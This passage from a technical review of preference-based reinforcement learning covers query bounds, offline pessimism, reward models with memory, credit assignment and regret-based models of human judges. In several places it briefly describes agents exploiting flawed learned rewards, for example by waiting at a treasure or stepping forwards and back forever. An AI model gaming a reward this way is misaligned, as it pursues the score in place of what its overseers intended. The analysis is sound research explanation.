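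The number of queries therefore depends on the Eluder dimension, which measures how often functions that agree on all the earlier trajectories can disagree on a new one. It is the length of the longest sequence of trajectories in which, for each trajectory, two functions in the class nearly agree on all the earlier ones but differ on it. For a weighted sum of d features it is roughly d, since d independent measurements determine all the weights. For a table of unrelated numbers it is the number of entries. With two states, two actions and ten steps, a table of rewards for each state, action and step has 40 entries, while a table with a separate return for every trajectory has over a million. Learning a return model therefore takes few queries only if something limits the returns it can represent.

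Wang and colleagues prove that an algorithm with this interface needs no more episodes than it would with true rewards. The number of queries is of the order of

d²κ² / g²

where d is the Eluder dimension (with an allowance for the unknown constant in the returns) and g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate. For a finite environment in which the judge compares single steps, this comes to H²S²A²κ²/ε². Take a 10 × 10 grid with four moves, ten steps, rewards between 0 and 1, and an acceptable loss of one point. The formula gives about 400 million queries, even without its constants and logarithms. Pace and colleagues' gridworld took 49. Such bounds describe how the worst case grows, and are no use for planning a budget of human time.

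The reduction also requires the judge to answer independently each time the same pair is shown, but a person who remembers the first answer will repeat it. Wang and colleagues express a similar doubt about an extension of their method in which one person ranks many copies of the same two items.

Finally, the agent has to know the link function. Suppose a judge prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 in 70% of cases, 2 to 3 in 80%, and 1 to 3 in 90.3%. The logistic curve explains these figures with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Another rising curve, made of straight lines, explains them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let the agent choose between outcome 2 for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of outcome 1 and a 39% chance of outcome 3. The gamble is worth −0.024 on the first set of scores and +0.005 on the second, so the right choice depends on the curve, and more comparisons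 of these outcomes would not reveal which curve is right. (The published proof has the two odds the other way round, which makes the certain outcome better on both sets of scores. Swapping them repairs the example.)

### Preferences without an underlying reward

If preferences form a cycle, no reward function can explain them and no policy is optimal in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues instead aim for the von Neumann winner, a possibly randomised policy whose trajectories win at least half of all comparisons against those of any other policy. Such a policy always exists. For example, when A always beats B, B always beats C and C always beats A, it chooses each with probability one third.

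They find it by turning learning into a game between two copies of the agent. Each copy earns a reward when the judge prefers its trajectory. If the judge looks only at the final state, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end, each copy can run an existing algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent controls. In a finite environment, this takes about S²AH³/ε² episodes. Every episode needs a judgement, so this method loses the interface's saving in queries. If the judge considers the whole trajectory, the agent needs a more complex algorithm that keeps a set of plausible preference functions and dynamics.

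The von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if preferences come from a reward and nothing is random. With randomness, it can favour a drug that helps most patients slightly more but kills a few, as counting wins did in the cancer example.

### What a fixed record has to contain

An agent that learns offline can't run new trajectories to settle its doubts. The algorithm of Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, handles these doubts by pessimism. It finds the return function that best fits N recorded comparisons and keeps all others that fit nearly as well. It then chooses the policy whose worst score under any of these functions is highest. Since comparisons don't determine the overall level of the returns, it always measures a policy's score relative to a reference, usually the recorded behaviour. If the dynamics are known, the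 policy falls short of any chosen target policy by at most about

Cκ √( log(M/δ) / N )

where M measures the size of the class of return functions. The coverage coefficient C measures how far a function that is nearly right on the recorded pairs can be wrong about the target policy. The record doesn't have to cover every possible behaviour, only the target's.

The recorded data has to cover whole trajectories, which is much harder than covering single steps. If the recorded behaviour takes the right action half the time at each step, every right action is common in the data, but only one trajectory in 1,024 gets all ten steps right. With 50 steps, only about one in 10¹⁵ does. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering single steps may not be enough, however much data there is, even when the true return is a sum of per-step rewards.

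Comparisons of whole trajectories can fail to determine the best actions even when every action appears in the data. Suppose a robot first chooses to move fast or slowly, then to grip firmly or lightly. In half of the recorded runs it is fast and light, in the other half it is slow and firm, and the judge finds the two equally good. This judgment fits a reward that adds one point each for speed and firmness, which would make fast and firm the best choice, but it also fits a reward that subtracts one point for each, which would make slow and light the best. Numerical rewards for each step would show which explanation is correct.

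If the data also include slow and light runs, comparing them with the fast and light ones shows the value of speed, and comparing them with the slow and firm ones shows the value of firmness. A reward model can add these two values to predict the return of a fast and firm run, even if nobody has recorded one. A return model that doesn't assume the values add up can't make this prediction, because the combination might be worth more or less than their sum. Learning history-dependent returns therefore requires data that cover more combinations.

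The pessimistic planning step is computationally hard in general. *Toward Conservative Planning from Human-AI Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) replaces the set of plausible functions with penalties. Its method, MCP, first fits a reward function and a dynamics model. In each round, it searches for an alternative reward function and dynamics model that make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded behaviour, with a penalty for departing from the fitted models on recorded data. It then shifts the policy towards actions that still score well under these alternatives.

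This adds a term to the bound that depends on how well the recorded data cover every intermediate policy MCP produces, as well as the target policy. The policy update also uses only the current state, although the theory allows returns that depend on history. For a task that requires scanning before stacking, the state would therefore have to include whether the scan has been done.

MCP had mixed results on eight Meta-World tasks. With 500 comparisons, it opened a drawer in 98.7% of attempts but completed the sweeping task in only 11.5%, compared with 87% for an ordinary reward model. It had the best average rank of the six preference-based methods. But its average success rate was 49%, the same as the ordinary reward model's and below the 54% of APPO, an earlier method whose guarantee needs stronger assumptions.

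### A rater with the wrong weights

Old comparisons may come from a rater who doesn't fully understand the task. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes such a rater with β, the usual measure of consistency, and λ, a measure of knowledge. The rater scores trajectories with weights that differ from the true ones by random errors of typical size 1/λ.

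The PSPL algorithm uses the old comparisons to form probability distributions over the true weights and the dynamics. In each new round it draws two samples from these distributions, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and receives a comparison of the resulting trajectories. The samples differ most where the agent is most uncertain, so the method explores without a separate bonus. PSPL is judged only by its final policy, so poor policies tried along the way don't count against it. After K rounds, the final policy's loss is at most on the order of 1/√K, and the bound is smaller if the old data already pointed to a good policy.

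A bound can shrink to zero only if the new answers reflect the true weights. A rater who kept applying the same wrong weights would lead any algorithm to the policy that rater likes best. Agnihotri and colleagues also report that a practical approximation of PSPL did better than existing methods in simulations and image generation.

### A hidden state in the judge

A judge's standard can also change during an episode. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024), Kausik and colleagues study feedback that depends on a partly hidden "reward-state", though the environment itself may be fully observable. They cite neuroscience research on internal states and research on reward machines, which are small sets of rules that track progress through a task and change the reward accordingly.

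If a user loses patience after an assistant's third question, the user's patience is a function of the visible history, because the number of questions is on record. A return model with the right features or a memory can therefore represent that patience.

If the hidden state is random, the same pair of trajectories gets different answers on different days. Suppose a judge values one trajectory 4 points more than another when in a bad mood and values them equally when in a good mood, and that both moods are equally common. The judge then prefers the first trajectory 98.2% of the time in a bad mood and 50% in a good mood, or 74.1% overall. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a gap of 1.05, although the average gap is 2, and more data would not correct the error. An agent that could pick up clues to the judge's mood would do better to keep a belief about it, as it would about a hidden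 part of the environment.

### From rankings to Markov rewards

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, use no probability model and start from a fixed ranking of trajectories in which some pairs may be incomparable. Representing incomparability takes more than one score. One trajectory is better than another if it does at least as well on every score and better on at least one. For example, two scores, peak toxicity and final tumour size, are enough to compare the trajectories of cancer patients who survive. In general, finding the smallest sufficient number of scores is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every ranking.

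Even a complete ranking of trajectories may not determine a ranking of policies. Drago and colleagues say that one policy dominates another only if it has a higher expected score under every scoring that respects the trajectory ranking. A policy meets this condition if, for every n, it is at least as likely as the other to produce one of the n best trajectories, and more likely for some n. Suppose trajectories A, B and C are ranked from best to worst. A policy that produces A or C with equal probability is more likely to produce the best trajectory than a policy that always produces B, but less likely to produce one of the best two, so neither dominates.

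One result bounds how much an agent can lose by replacing a history-dependent return with a Markov reward. The method chooses the trajectory scores and the reward together, so that the sums of the rewards come as close as possible to the scores. Let η be the sum of the squared errors that remain. If η is zero, a Markov reward can represent the ranking exactly. Otherwise, with a single score per trajectory, the loss is at most 2√η. This is because the reward misstates each trajectory's return, and hence each policy's value, by at most √η, and choosing between two policies can double the error.

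The scanning task shows how loose this limit can be. Scanning and then stacking is worth 1, and the other three trajectories are worth 0. The closest sums of Markov rewards are ¾ for doing both, ¼ for doing either one alone, and −¼ for doing neither. Every error is ¼, so η is ¼ and the limit allows a loss of 1, the task's entire value. The actual loss is zero because doing both still scores highest. But if the robot had to do exactly one of the two, the closest Markov reward would give all four trajectories ½, and the agent could lose the task's entire value. The calculation also needs a list of all trajectories, which is feasible only for very small problems.

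### Where practical systems break the assumptions

Nearly all of these proofs assume that the model can represent the true return, and many of the algorithms search through every function that fits the data. Practical systems instead train a few neural networks, on the assumption that their disagreements reflect the whole range of possibilities. OPRIDE's proof and its two-network implementation differ in this way.

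Real judges also don't follow a known curve. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, an agent that fits the plain logistic curve will estimate a true gap of 1 as 0.89 and a true gap of 5 as 2.8. Large gaps shrink the most, so the agent will underrate disasters when it evaluates a gamble. Errors that favour one kind of behaviour are worse. The people who rewarded every hit of the ball in Pong were consistent, and no link function would have recovered the game's score from their answers.

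The proofs about trajectories also assume that the judge compares complete episodes, but robots and game-playing agents usually learn from comparisons of clips that last a second or two. Extending a guarantee to clips requires an assumption about how people value a clip when they can't see how the episode began or ended.

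## Return models with memory, from 2022

Suppose an agent moves around a square field that contains a key and some treasure. Each step at the treasure earns one point, but only if the agent has already visited the key. Its state consists only of its position. The agent makes two round trips from its starting point, one to the key and one to the treasure, where it stays for 40 steps. Its return is 40 if it visits the key first and 0 if it visits the treasure first. Both runs contain exactly the same positions and actions in a different order, so any reward based on the current position and action gives them the same total. If both runs are equally common, the best prediction from such a reward is 20 for each.

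In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) tested return models with memory on this task and similar ones. "Non-Markovian" rewards depend on earlier events.

### A return with a hidden state

Early and colleagues assume that the judge watches a trajectory from start to finish and carries a hidden state h from one step to the next:

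G = Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

The function δ updates the hidden state h after every step, and R gives a reward that depends on h. In the treasure task, h is a single bit that switches from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches the key. The reward equals h at the treasure and 0 everywhere else. The learning system has to infer both functions and the starting value of h from trajectories and their returns.

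The team compared four neural networks:

1. A memoryless network looks at each step on its own, gives it a reward and adds up the rewards, as the reward models of 2017 did.
2. An "embedding space" network reads the trajectory with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that updates a short list of numbers at every step. It predicts the return from the final contents of this memory.
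3. An "instance space" network uses the same kind of memory but outputs a reward at every step and adds these up.
4. The last network does the same, but its output layers receive the current step as well as the memory. The memory then only has to hold what the current step doesn't show.

The embedding space network predicts a return without any rewards, and a reinforcement learning algorithm needs rewards. The team recovers them by reading off the predicted return g after every step and taking the difference:

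rₜ = gₜ − gₜ₋₁, with g₀ = 0

The intermediate values cancel, so these rewards always add up to the final prediction. For the same reason, training on final returns doesn't constrain the intermediate values. A network that predicts 0, 900, −300 and finally 40 fits a return of 40 just as well as one whose predictions rise steadily to 40.

A synthetic teacher labelled every trajectory with its exact numerical return, and training minimised the squared error of the predictions. An exact return gives the network much more information than a comparison, since it fixes both the differences between trajectories' returns and their overall level. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, had already analysed the memoryless version of this problem, in which the agent estimates single-step rewards by least squares from one total score per trajectory. Early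 and colleagues chose numerical returns because they are the simplest labels to learn from, and left comparisons and human judges to future work.

### Keys, timers and chargers

In four of the tasks, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps and observes only its position:

- In Timer, the treasure costs one point per step for the first 50 steps and then pays one point per step.
- In Moving, the treasure pays one point per step but slides left and right.
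- In Key, it pays only after the agent has collected the key.
- In Charger, it pays an amount that grows by 0.02 for every step the agent has spent in a charging zone, up to 1.

The team let an agent move at random and kept 5,000 trajectories per task, chosen to cover a wide range of outcomes. The fifth task was a version of Lunar Lander in which the craft has to spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover. Random actions would almost never achieve this, so its 9,762 trajectories came from agents learning from the true reward.

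The table gives the mean squared error of predicted returns on unseen trajectories. For Lunar Lander, the team divided all returns by 100 and averaged only the best five of ten networks, because many of the others had got stuck early in training.

| Network | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger | Lunar Lander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 130.8 | 22.2 | 7.76 | 7.78 | 2.30 |
| Memory, return at the end | 3.15 | 13.0 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
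| Memory, reward at each step | 7.31 | 11.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 1.22 |
| Memory and current step | 0.61 | 5.31 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

In Timer, where returns lie between −50 and 50, the memoryless network was typically off by about 11 points and the best network by less than one. Moving was harder because the network has to track the treasure's position at every moment.

Good predictions of the return did not guarantee good predictions of the rewards. The embedding space network had a mean squared error of 102 on the single-step rewards in Timer, although the true rewards are never larger than 1. The memoryless network's error was 0.22 and the best network's was 0.07. The embedding space network's errors cancel when summed over the whole trajectory, like potential shaping, so they would leave the best policy unchanged if the agent could see the memory and did not discount. But the agents discounted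 later rewards by 1% per step, which prevents the errors from cancelling exactly, and huge rewards at the wrong moments make learning unstable anyway.

### Giving the memory to the agent

As in the scanning task, the policy needs the memory too. The team therefore runs the learned network alongside the environment. After each step the network updates its memory, appends it to the agent's state and calculates the reward from both. The reward is Markov in this larger state, so the team can use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm without changes.

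Agents trained on the true reward but without the hidden state did poorly, as expected. Of the learned models, the network that used both its memory and the current step produced the best agents. In Timer and Lunar Lander, these agents did better than those given the true reward and the true hidden state. In Lunar Lander, the learned reward was higher in the upper half of the hover zone, where a craft is less likely to drop out by accident, and it guided the craft upwards from the pad. Agents trained with the other two memory networks almost never learned to hover.

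The memory was easy to inspect because the team had limited it to two numbers, knowing in advance that two would be enough. In Key, the points for "key" and "no key" formed separate groups. But when the team left an agent at the treasure without the key, the memory slowly drifted from the "no key" group to the "key" group, and the model began giving reward. They suspect this happened because very few training trajectories spent long at the treasure without the key. An agent could easily exploit a model that rewards waiting, and these models were no longer updated once the agents began to learn.

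### Narrower than a POMDP

Early and colleagues point out that the hidden state in their setting depends on what happens in the environment but never influences what happens next, which makes the setting narrower than a POMDP. In their Key task, the treasure counts only if the agent has the key. If the key also opened a door on the way to the treasure, the agent's next position would depend on whether it held the key, and the model would no longer apply.

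A second restriction is that h is deterministic: anyone who knows δ and has the full record of states and actions can calculate it exactly. A robot that can't tell whether its fingers hold a brick needs a probabilistic belief instead, and researchers began to build such beliefs into reward learning in 2024. The judge's hidden "reward-state" in Kausik and colleagues' theory can also be random.

Within these limits, the mathematics is the same whether h represents a fact about the world missing from the state or something in the judge's mind.

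### From returns to human comparisons

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to comparisons made by people. A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence through "attention", in which each position draws on other positions to a learned degree. Kim, Park and colleagues questioned earlier reward models' assumptions that the reward depends only on the current step and that every step counts equally towards the judgement. They cited psychological research in which people's overall ratings depend heavily on a few remarkable moments.

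The model scores a segment σ of H steps as

score(σ) = Σₜ wₜ r̂ₜ

and puts the difference between two scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward r̂ₜ depends on everything in the segment up to step t. The weight wₜ depends on the entire segment, including what comes later, because a judge who has seen a robot fall over may decide in hindsight that an earlier stumble was what mattered. Two parts of the network produce these numbers. The first reads the segment in order and summarises the history at each step. The second, a single attention layer, turns each summary into a reward and works out how much attention the other steps pay to it. The weights are the averages of these amounts and add up to 1.

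To train an agent, the team labels every recorded step with r̂ₜ, without its weight. The network calculates r̂ₜ from the preceding H steps. The agent therefore maximises a different quantity from the score fitted to people's choices. Suppose one segment has rewards of 4 and 0 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another has rewards of 3 and 3 with equal weights. The scores are 3.6 and 3, so the model predicts that people prefer the first. The rewards add up to 4 and 6, so the agent favours the second. In the main experiments, the policy also received only the current state, whereas Early and colleagues' agents received the memory as well.

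The agents learned offline from standard data sets. The researchers made all the comparisons themselves, between 100 and 1,000 per data set. The table shows average scores over eight runs, on scales where higher is better.

| Tasks | Memoryless | LSTM | Preference Transformer | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
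| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The new model came close to the true reward, but memory explains only part of its lead. The LSTM model, adapted from Early and colleagues' design, also has memory, but it barely beat the memoryless model in the mazes and did worse with the robot arm. In the second row, the whole advantage comes from Hopper, since all three models scored about the same on Walker. The *Preference Transformer* also did well with a synthetic teacher that added up single-step rewards, a standard that requires no memory. Kim and colleagues think the history helps the network produce rewards that are easier to learn from, whatever standard the judge uses.

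Stronger evidence for memory comes from teaching the Hopper robot to do two backflips in a single jump. It learned to do this using a reward with memory and 300 human comparisons, while an agent with a memoryless reward failed. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has turned since it left the ground.

Later researchers have worked on both the model and the source of the comparisons. *PrefMoE* (2026) drops the assumption that all answers come from one consistent judge. It trains several "expert" networks on top of a transformer and learns which of them to use for each comparison, so that judges with different criteria don't have to share one reward function. In *RLAF* (2025), a finite automaton makes the comparisons. It moves between a fixed set of states as events occur, for example from "no key" to "key". The agent that learns from it is provably close to optimal for the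 history-dependent task if the preferences are consistent, the reward model is flexible enough and the agent explores enough. But anyone who can write the automaton already knows what the agent has to remember, and could add that to its state directly.

### Which steps deserve the credit

A judge's answer covers a whole segment, but a reinforcement learning algorithm must determine which steps to repeat. This is the credit assignment problem, and adding memory to the return model doesn't solve it. Suppose the agent fetches the key and then waits at the treasure in every preferred run in a data set, and does neither in every rejected run. A model that assigns all the credit to fetching the key predicts every answer correctly, but an agent trained on it would fetch the key and never go to the treasure.

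Skalse and colleagues' proof that such ambiguities are harmless assumes that the answer to every possible comparison is known, including one between a run with the key alone and a run with both. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, explain that with fewer answers, many reward functions fit the data, training picks one more or less arbitrarily, and its rewards may be wrong in situations that nobody has judged.

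*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used comparisons of whole trajectories and suggests that harder credit assignment caused the noise in its results. Shorter segments would make it easier to find the decisive step, but they would also cut off the history that a model with memory has to learn from.

Verma and Metcalf's method, Hindsight PRIOR, adds a guess about which steps matter. It trains a transformer to predict the next state from the preceding ones, and measures how much attention the prediction pays to each step. It then divides the reward model's own predicted return Ĝ in these proportions:

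target for step t = αₜ Ĝ

where αₜ is the step's share of the attention. If Ĝ is 10 and one step gets half of the attention, that step's target is 5. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus the squared distance between the rewards and these targets. The reward model itself stays memoryless.

In Meta-World, the method reached 66% of the success rate of an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE, on which it is based, reached 56%. In a set of simulated walking and balancing tasks, it earned 59% of that agent's reward, and PEBBLE earned 48%. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the answers wrong than PEBBLE did with none wrong. Dividing the return equally among the steps brought little or no improvement over PEBBLE, so the attention weights contribute to the method's advantage.

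The reasoning behind these targets is that people judge a clip by the few moments they notice. The experiments couldn't test this because the synthetic teacher counted every step. Verma and Metcalf concede that the states that matter for predicting the future may not be the ones that matter to a particular person. The targets within a clip also all have the same sign. If a clip's predicted return is negative, its most important step gets the most negative target, even if that step was the one thing the robot did well.

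The importance weights in the *Preference Transformer* are a possible, more direct solution to the problem. In a maze, they rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. But *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the weights are hard to interpret because they are learned from the same labels for whole segments. It instead uses separate weights to focus the reward model's training on key steps.

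Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid scoring single steps when they train the policy. They regard the problem as a mismatch, since the network learns to rank whole segments and is then asked about individual steps. Their method also fits step scores whose sum A(τ) predicts the preferences, but it only ever uses the sum. The policy π learns to imitate recorded actions by maximising

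Σ_τ exp(A(τ)/λ) Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

With λ = 1, each action in a segment that scores 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one in a segment that scores 0. A small λ concentrates learning on a few segments, and a large λ makes the policy copy good and bad segments alike. PAWS sets λ automatically from the number of segments that should effectively contribute.

A bad action in a good segment gets the same weight as the good actions around it. The method therefore needs varied data, so that the bad action also appears in poor segments, where its weight is low. The method outperformed earlier ones on simulated walking and manipulation tasks, with preferences supplied by a program that had access to the true rewards or values.

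### Marking progress in a simulated house

Another solution is to ask people when something good or bad happened. Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) did this at DeepMind on a very large scale in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their agent lived in a simulated 3D house, where a person gave it instructions such as "Take the tissue roll and put it on the bathtub" or asked it questions. Each five-minute session had its own rooms, tasks and conversation, so any two sessions had too little in common for a useful comparison.

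People watched recordings of single sessions from the agent's point of view. They clicked wherever the agent made progress towards its goal or moved away from it, about 14 times per session. The researchers collected 5.1 million marks on 364,690 sessions.

Each mark is in effect a comparison between two moments of the same session. The return model gives a utility U to the session so far, written x≤ₜ. For an earlier moment t and a later moment t′ with only positive marks between them, the loss is

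−log σ(U(x≤ₜ′) − U(x≤ₜ))

where σ is the logistic curve. If all the marks are negative, the two utilities swap places, and if the signs are mixed, the system skips the pair. A transformer combines the images with the dialogue and passes the result to an LSTM, so U can depend on an instruction from a minute ago or an object that is no longer in view. The agent has the same kind of memory. This matters because it sees only what is in front of it, though the raters saw no more of the house than it did.

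The reward for a step is the change in utility, U(x≤ₜ₊₁) − U(x≤ₜ). Early and colleagues' embedding space network uses the same formula and did poorly in Timer, but its only labels were returns at the end, while DeepMind's model learns from the marks how the utility should change along the way. The formula also removes one incentive to cheat, because an agent that repeatedly picks up and drops an object gains nothing as long as the utility falls back to its earlier level each time.

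The agent first learned to imitate human players and then trained on replays of recorded instructions. In live sessions, people rated 89% of its interactions as successful, which was 93% of the human success rate (a figure caption gives 92%) and significantly better than imitation alone. When the instruction was to put one object next to another, reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. Agents trained on hand-written rewards for six test tasks did well on those tasks but poorly with people. For tower building, the team did two rounds of new sessions, new marks and retraining, and the second agent scored higher than human players.

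This is much stronger evidence from human judgement than anything else in this line of work, but it took millions of marks, whereas Kim and colleagues used hundreds of comparisons. The method also depends on people recognising progress. Abramson and colleagues warn that an agent may become short-sighted if raters mark a necessary detour as a step backwards. In the treasure task, a rater who doesn't know about the key would mark the walk towards it as a mistake.

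### Progress without new labels

Models that estimate progress have since become their own research field in robotics. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey this field in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*. They explain that a signal at the end of a task doesn't show whether the robot is advancing, standing still or undoing earlier progress at a given moment.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained such a model on more than a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, with some videos of people. This vision-language model reads an instruction and the video so far, and estimates after each frame how much of the task is complete. For successful demonstrations, the training target rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. This gives some credit to every stage, including a trip to fetch a key, but it assumes that all stages contribute at the same rate.

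Failed attempts have no such target, so the model also learns from comparisons, which the researchers generate without human raters. These comparisons rank a success above a failure at the same task, a video that fits the instruction above one that doesn't, and a video played forwards above one that runs partly or wholly backwards. Playing a video backwards changes only the order of its frames, so a memoryless reward would give both versions the same total, as it did with the two trips to the key and the treasure.

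*Robometer* was about a third better than earlier models at telling successful from poorer attempts. In each of several uses, robots trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative. To keep the model from using length as a sign of quality, Liang and colleagues reduce every video to eight frames in training. This makes the model's memory coarse, and it can miss a brief event that falls between two frames.

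Generated comparisons can't supply a particular person's reason for preferring one behaviour. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks people to choose the better clip and pick labels that explain the choice, and the reward model has to predict both. The labels narrow down which features of a clip led to the preference. But the reward still depends only on the features of the current step, so a reason such as "it fetched the key first" can affect the reward only if those features record that the agent has the key.

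## What people judge when they compare two clips, from 2022

Nearly all the reward models described so far assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. But viewers may also care about what is likely to happen after the clip ends. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads straight for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so someone judging by partial return would prefer the first, even though the car is about to crash.

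The same difficulty arises wherever the reward is constant until the end. Most clips from a chess game have a partial return of zero, whether the player is winning or losing.

### Judging by regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V\*(s) be the return that the best policy can expect from state s. If nothing in the environment is random, a clip that starts in state s₀ and ends H steps later in state s_H has

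regret = V\*(s₀) − (r₀ + … + r_{H−1} + V\*(s_H))

The first term is the best return available at the start. The bracket adds what the robot collected during the clip to the best return still available at the end. Perfect behaviour has a regret of 0, and anything worse has a positive regret. The model puts regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the return, with the sign reversed because less regret is better:

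P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Suppose a robot is in a corridor, five squares from its goal, and loses one point for every step. The best return from k squares away is then −k. In clip A, the robot takes two steps towards the goal. In clip B, it takes two steps away from the goal, into a dead end, and picks up a coin worth one point.

| Clip | Partial return | Best return still available | Regret |
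|---|---|---|---|
| A: two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
| B: two steps into the dead end, with a coin | −1 | −7 | −5 − (−1 − 7) = 3 |

A judge who goes by partial return picks B 73% of the time, while one who goes by regret picks A 95% of the time. The two models predict the same preferences if both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode without randomness, because there are no later rewards to consider. They can differ on fragments of episodes, which are what people usually compare.

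When chance plays a part, a good decision can turn out badly. The general definition removes luck by scoring each action on its expected result:

regret = Σₜ [ V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage of an action, Q\* − V\*, is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Under this definition, a judge prefers a clip of someone turning down a bad lottery ticket to one of someone buying a bad ticket and winning. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are asked.

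### A delivery game with human judges

To compare the models, the team collected data from 143 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They first learned to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either one ended the episode. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road, coins earned $1, and roadblocks cost $1. The participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips, each three moves long, on a 10 × 10 map.

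The team discarded data from 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The cross-entropy loss on held-out comparisons was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people also tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more.

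Regret clearly fits better, though 0.57 is still a high loss. Some of that loss is unavoidable because people could call a pair equal, and any model's loss on such an answer is at least 0.69. The team also chose many pairs because the models disagree on them. This makes the models easier to tell apart, but the gap between them would probably be smaller for randomly chosen clips.

Learning a reward under the regret model takes more computation, because V\* changes whenever the learned reward does. The team prepared a set of policies in advance and calculated how much of the reward's six components each policy would collect. The value of a policy under any new reward is then a weighted sum of those amounts, and the highest of these values approximates V\*. This shortcut is harder to apply to a neural network that learns its own features.

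With about 180 comparisons or more, both models produced near-optimal driving. With about 20 to 90 comparisons, the regret model did so more often. The data gave the partial return model an advantage, because the team had collected 375 of the comparisons in a second round specifically to help it. With only the first-round comparisons, the partial return model produced policies worse than random driving.

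### What the answers can reveal

Knox and colleagues also prove that comparisons based on regret contain enough information to find the best policies. They assume that every pair of clips of some fixed length appears infinitely often, that the judge picks the clip with less regret more than half the time, and that the learner can consider every possible reward function. Regret is never negative, so the clips the judge ranks highest are exactly those that consist of optimal actions, and they show which actions are optimal in each state. Any reward function that reproduces the judge's answers therefore has the same optimal policies as the true reward, although the two functions may differ.

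Unlike the results for partial return, this proof holds even if the judge never makes mistakes. Suppose a robot can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should take it. A judge who always prefers the higher partial return ranks the win first, the safe option second and the loss third. The ranking is the same if the prize is only 9, although the robot should then take the safe option. A judge who always prefers the lower regret ranks even the losing gamble above the safe option when the prize is 11, and ranks the safe option above even the winning gamble when the prize is 9.

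Partial return also leaves a gap that noisy answers don't close, because comparisons of equally long clips don't fix the overall level of the rewards. In the corridor, turning the cost of one point per step into a bonus of one point would change no predicted answer, but it would make the robot avoid the goal forever. (Skalse and colleagues could recover the reward exactly because they also allowed comparisons between clips of different lengths.)

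The extra information in the regret model comes from the judge. Someone who can rank all clips by regret already recognises the best action in every state. It is reasonable to assume people can do this for a delivery van on a small map, but not for a task they want a machine to do because they can't do it well themselves.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Systems built on partial return work well, which is puzzling if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The standard method fits a number to each step so that the clips' totals predict people's choices. If people choose by regret, those numbers are the optimal advantages, and the system then uses them as if they were rewards.

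This mistake is harmless when the advantages are exact. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so the highest total from any state is 0, and only taking the best action every time achieves it. In the corridor without the coin, a step towards the goal scores 0 and a step away scores −2. The advantage is the true reward after potential shaping with Φ = V\*, and this shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

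It also makes learning easier, because the agent finds out immediately whether an action was good. In 100 simulated grid worlds, agents learned faster from estimated advantages than from the true reward.

Errors in the estimates cause problems. The comparisons also don't determine the overall level of the advantages, so a network might learn 1.5 for a step towards the goal and −0.5 for a step away. These numbers predict the same answers as 0 and −2, but the robot can now gain a point by stepping forwards and back, and it will repeat this forever instead of finishing. If the level is too low, every loop loses points, and an agent will try to end the episode even in a task where it should keep going.

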